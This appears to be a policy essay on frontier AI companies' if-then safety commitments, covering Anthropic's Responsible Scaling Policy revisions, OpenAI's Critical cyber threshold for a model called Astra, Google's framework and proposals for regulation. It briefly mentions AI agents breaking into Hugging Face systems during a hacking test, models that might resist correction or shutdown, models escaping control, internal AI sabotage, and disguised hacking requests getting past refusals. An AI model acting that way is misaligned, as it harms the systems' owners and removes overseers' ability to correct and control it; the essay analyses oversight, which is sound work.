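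Google's decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring had weaker consequences. Google reported, based on hacking exercises, that the model had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, meaning that a later version might reach the critical level within months. It began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards, but kept the model on sale. An early warning should work this way if the critical level is some distance away. But the public would bear the harm if Google had misjudged the distance, and outsiders had little information with which to check. Google had published its first safety document on the model about three weeks after releasing a trial version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

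Later evidence suggests that the companies made both biology decisions before the danger existed. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices closely resembles an experiment that Karnofsky had proposed. The 5.2% success rate with AI was below the 10% in his example, and the tasks covered only part of the work of making a weapon. But that rate is based on about four successes, so the true rate could have been as high as 13%. Even if both decisions were false alarms, they imposed little burden, because the safeguards affected a narrow set of requests and the companies could have removed them. The companies also gained experience in building filters before they clearly needed them.

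### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. But it added that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the framework that contained the threshold.

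The old promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version had a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic said it would also urge the US government to regulate.

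Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and maintaining a public list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding. Stronger protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the industry.

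Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its rules. If it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules also discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals did not follow. He also argued that the ASL-3 protections had taken enormous effort, that protection against the most capable attackers was not yet possible, and that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

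Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments in a way that a report admitting to high risk will not. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation. But they ended up with a more positive view than they started with, because they prefer an honest statement to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and because no other leading developer published comparable reports on its internal models.

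Anthropic's argument about competition is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If four companies have equally capable models and one withdraws its model, a terrorist can use another, so the risk hardly falls. But suppose each of the four has an independent 1% chance of its model escaping its control. If one company stops, the chance of at least one escape falls from about 3.9% to 3.0%, unless its rivals become more reckless as a result.

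Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. In one situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

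If Anthropic thinks there is an even chance that a careless rival is three months behind, neither condition holds and it has no duty to wait. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. Anthropic's promise to delay now doesn't bind it when it is unsure what competitors are doing, whereas before 2026 it added safeguards when it was unsure what a model could do.

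### OpenAI's highest threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet decided how it would respond to a Critical model.

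On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It made this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Separately, it paused part of its training for two weeks after AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Astra had no part in the break-in.

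According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to approved testers.

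The commitment clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company announced its doubt before it had proof, held back a large training run until 28 August, and accepted extra monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored. Outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, which the company wrote while deciding whether they were adequate.

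OpenAI also judged for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so about one in twelve got past the model's own training. Filters and account checks should stop many of those, but OpenAI had not said in advance how many would have to get through for it to postpone the release.

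### The frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds it had imagined years earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules are meant to cover training as well as release.

The third version of Google's framework, from September 2025, added a critical level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and covered models that might resist being corrected or shut down. Google also promised to review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a critical level. Like Anthropic, it treats the strongest security measures partly as the whole industry's responsibility, because protecting one company's models from theft achieves less if its rivals' models are easy to steal.

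Anthropic has kept version 3 but tightened parts of it. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Some of the non-binding goals have also produced results. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. According to its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

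In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier.

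The pause shows that a company can hold back a model while its rivals carry on, which weakens the argument that competition makes this impossible. But Anthropic can end the pause at any time. Stopping general release also does not by itself reduce the risks of using models inside the company, where Anthropic expects AI sabotage to become a danger first.

### Four further objections

Critics also object that the thresholds are vague. Google's 2024 level for biology was a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert", and testers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "significantly". Karnofsky proposed testing something close to the dangerous act itself, and the Astra case supports this approach. OpenAI's threshold required attacks on "many" well-protected systems without defining the number, but working attacks on a real browser and operating system left little doubt that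 the threshold had been met. Research ability is harder to measure. Anthropic has revised its new threshold for automated research twice and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Companies also judge their own models. In its first annual review, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of tests three days late. In other tests, it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and this can make a model look safer than it is. The company now has to arrange an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report on a highly capable model omits important information. Its own officers and governing bodies judge whether an omission is important enough to require a review.

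Defenders can reply that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have decided several doubtful cases against their own commercial interests. Those decisions count in the companies' favour, but we mostly learn about the cases in which a company raised the alarm. If a company wrongly concluded that its model was below a threshold, it would usually publish the same reassuring statement as if it had been right.

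Another problem is that companies can move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for entry-level research work, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. In May 2025, eight days before first releasing a model under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights. Version 3 also dropped references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Six weeks later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own.

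Some revisions were sensible. The first policy required a fixed safety margin between the tested model and the threshold, for the same reason that a statutory trigger has to take effect early, but Anthropic found that nobody could measure the margin reliably. Anthropic also excluded insiders because few employees could steal a model and the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Anyone can check the changes in the record the company publishes. A ban on all revisions would preserve bad thresholds. It would be enough to apply the old threshold to any model already in training when a company announces the change.

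California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which partly answers the last objection, that no law stands behind the promises. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a compliance framework for its statutory duties, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May 2026, while its Preparedness Framework continued to cover practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The most ambitious promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce, because they tend to be in the voluntary documents.

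Karnofsky foresaw much of this in 2024, when he wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that such commitments were mainly useful for trying out ideas that governments could later enforce. They have served that purpose fairly well, since the California, New York and EU rules all build on the companies' frameworks.

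### What a regulator would have to add

Before relying on if-then commitments, a government would need measurements by people the developer does not control. These testers would need access to the model before release and without its safety filters, and enough time to get its best performance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring this by law, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI progress. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, but a law would have to prevent companies from dismissing them after an unwelcome result.

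The law would also need a default for unclear results. Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous capability, which is a reasonable default. A regulator could require every large developer to do the same, and let the developer remove the safeguards once it had shown that the model was below the threshold. A missing test should count as an unclear result, because otherwise a company could avoid the safeguards by not testing.

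This default would cause more false alarms, so it should apply to filters, security and limited access, which a company can later relax. A long ban should still require evidence that the model is dangerous and that milder measures would fail. Officials would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the developer's own result would stand.

To deter a company from breaking a rule, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught would have to exceed what the company gains. If a developer would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $400 million, which is 400 times California's maximum. A regulator could instead order the developer to withdraw the model until it complied, but that works only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

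Applying the same rules to every company selling in a large market would also weaken much of Anthropic's argument about competition, because a careful developer would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals by waiting. It could still fall behind a foreign developer that sold elsewhere or published its weights. A government could allow a narrow exemption for that case, like the one Anthropic once wrote into its own policy, but it should require the developer to prove that the foreign rival exists and let officials judge the proof.
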